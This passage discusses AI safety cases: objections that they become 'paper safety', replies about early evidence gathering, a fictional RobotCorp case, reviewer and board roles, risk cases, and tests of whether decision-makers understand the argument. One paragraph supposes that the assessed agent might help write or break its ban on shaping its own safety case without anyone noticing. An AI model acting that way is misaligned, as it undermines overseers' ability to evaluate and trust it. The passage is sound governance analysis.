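Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for documents that merely rubber-stamp a decision. They also discuss an objection from AI safety researchers that safety cases harm people's thinking and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. An employee whose job is to argue that a system is safe may well look harder for supporting facts than for problems.

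Defenders of safety cases reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks from the start of development until the system's retirement. Engineers can then change the design when they find a problem, instead of explaining it away just before launch. This is a good answer for a developer that starts early, but a case written in the last week before a release is still open to the objection.

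The RobotCorp example gives the reply some support. Its team listed 18 ways the argument could fail, restricted the agent to one department, and ended up arguing for more funding instead of deployment. But RobotCorp is fictional, so its team faced no pressure from a launch date or competitors. A real company under that pressure might have declared more of the 18 problems solved.

It helps to separate the roles, as in the process Buhl and colleagues describe, where the developer writes the safety case, someone else reviews it, and a board or regulator decides. A second team could also write a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities such as the UK's Ministry of Defence have considered risk cases and rejected them. But risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, so the rejection is weaker evidence against using the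 two together.

AI adds a further difficulty because the system being assessed may help write its own safety case. RobotCorp's draft gives no weight to the agent's own tests and descriptions unless someone confirms them independently, and it bars the agent from the safety case and the review process. According to the draft, this ban is so far only a policy, and the agent might break it without anyone noticing.

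The person who approves the release may also not understand the argument. One member of the RobotCorp team warned that a well-built argument can make people feel that they understand it before they do. Barrett and colleagues suggest testing the decision-maker's understanding. An expert could plant an error in the safety case and see whether the decision-maker finds it, or change one fact and ask which claims would become weaker. They have not yet tried these tests on anyone, so it's unclear whether a busy executive would pass, or whether a company would delay a release if its executive failed.
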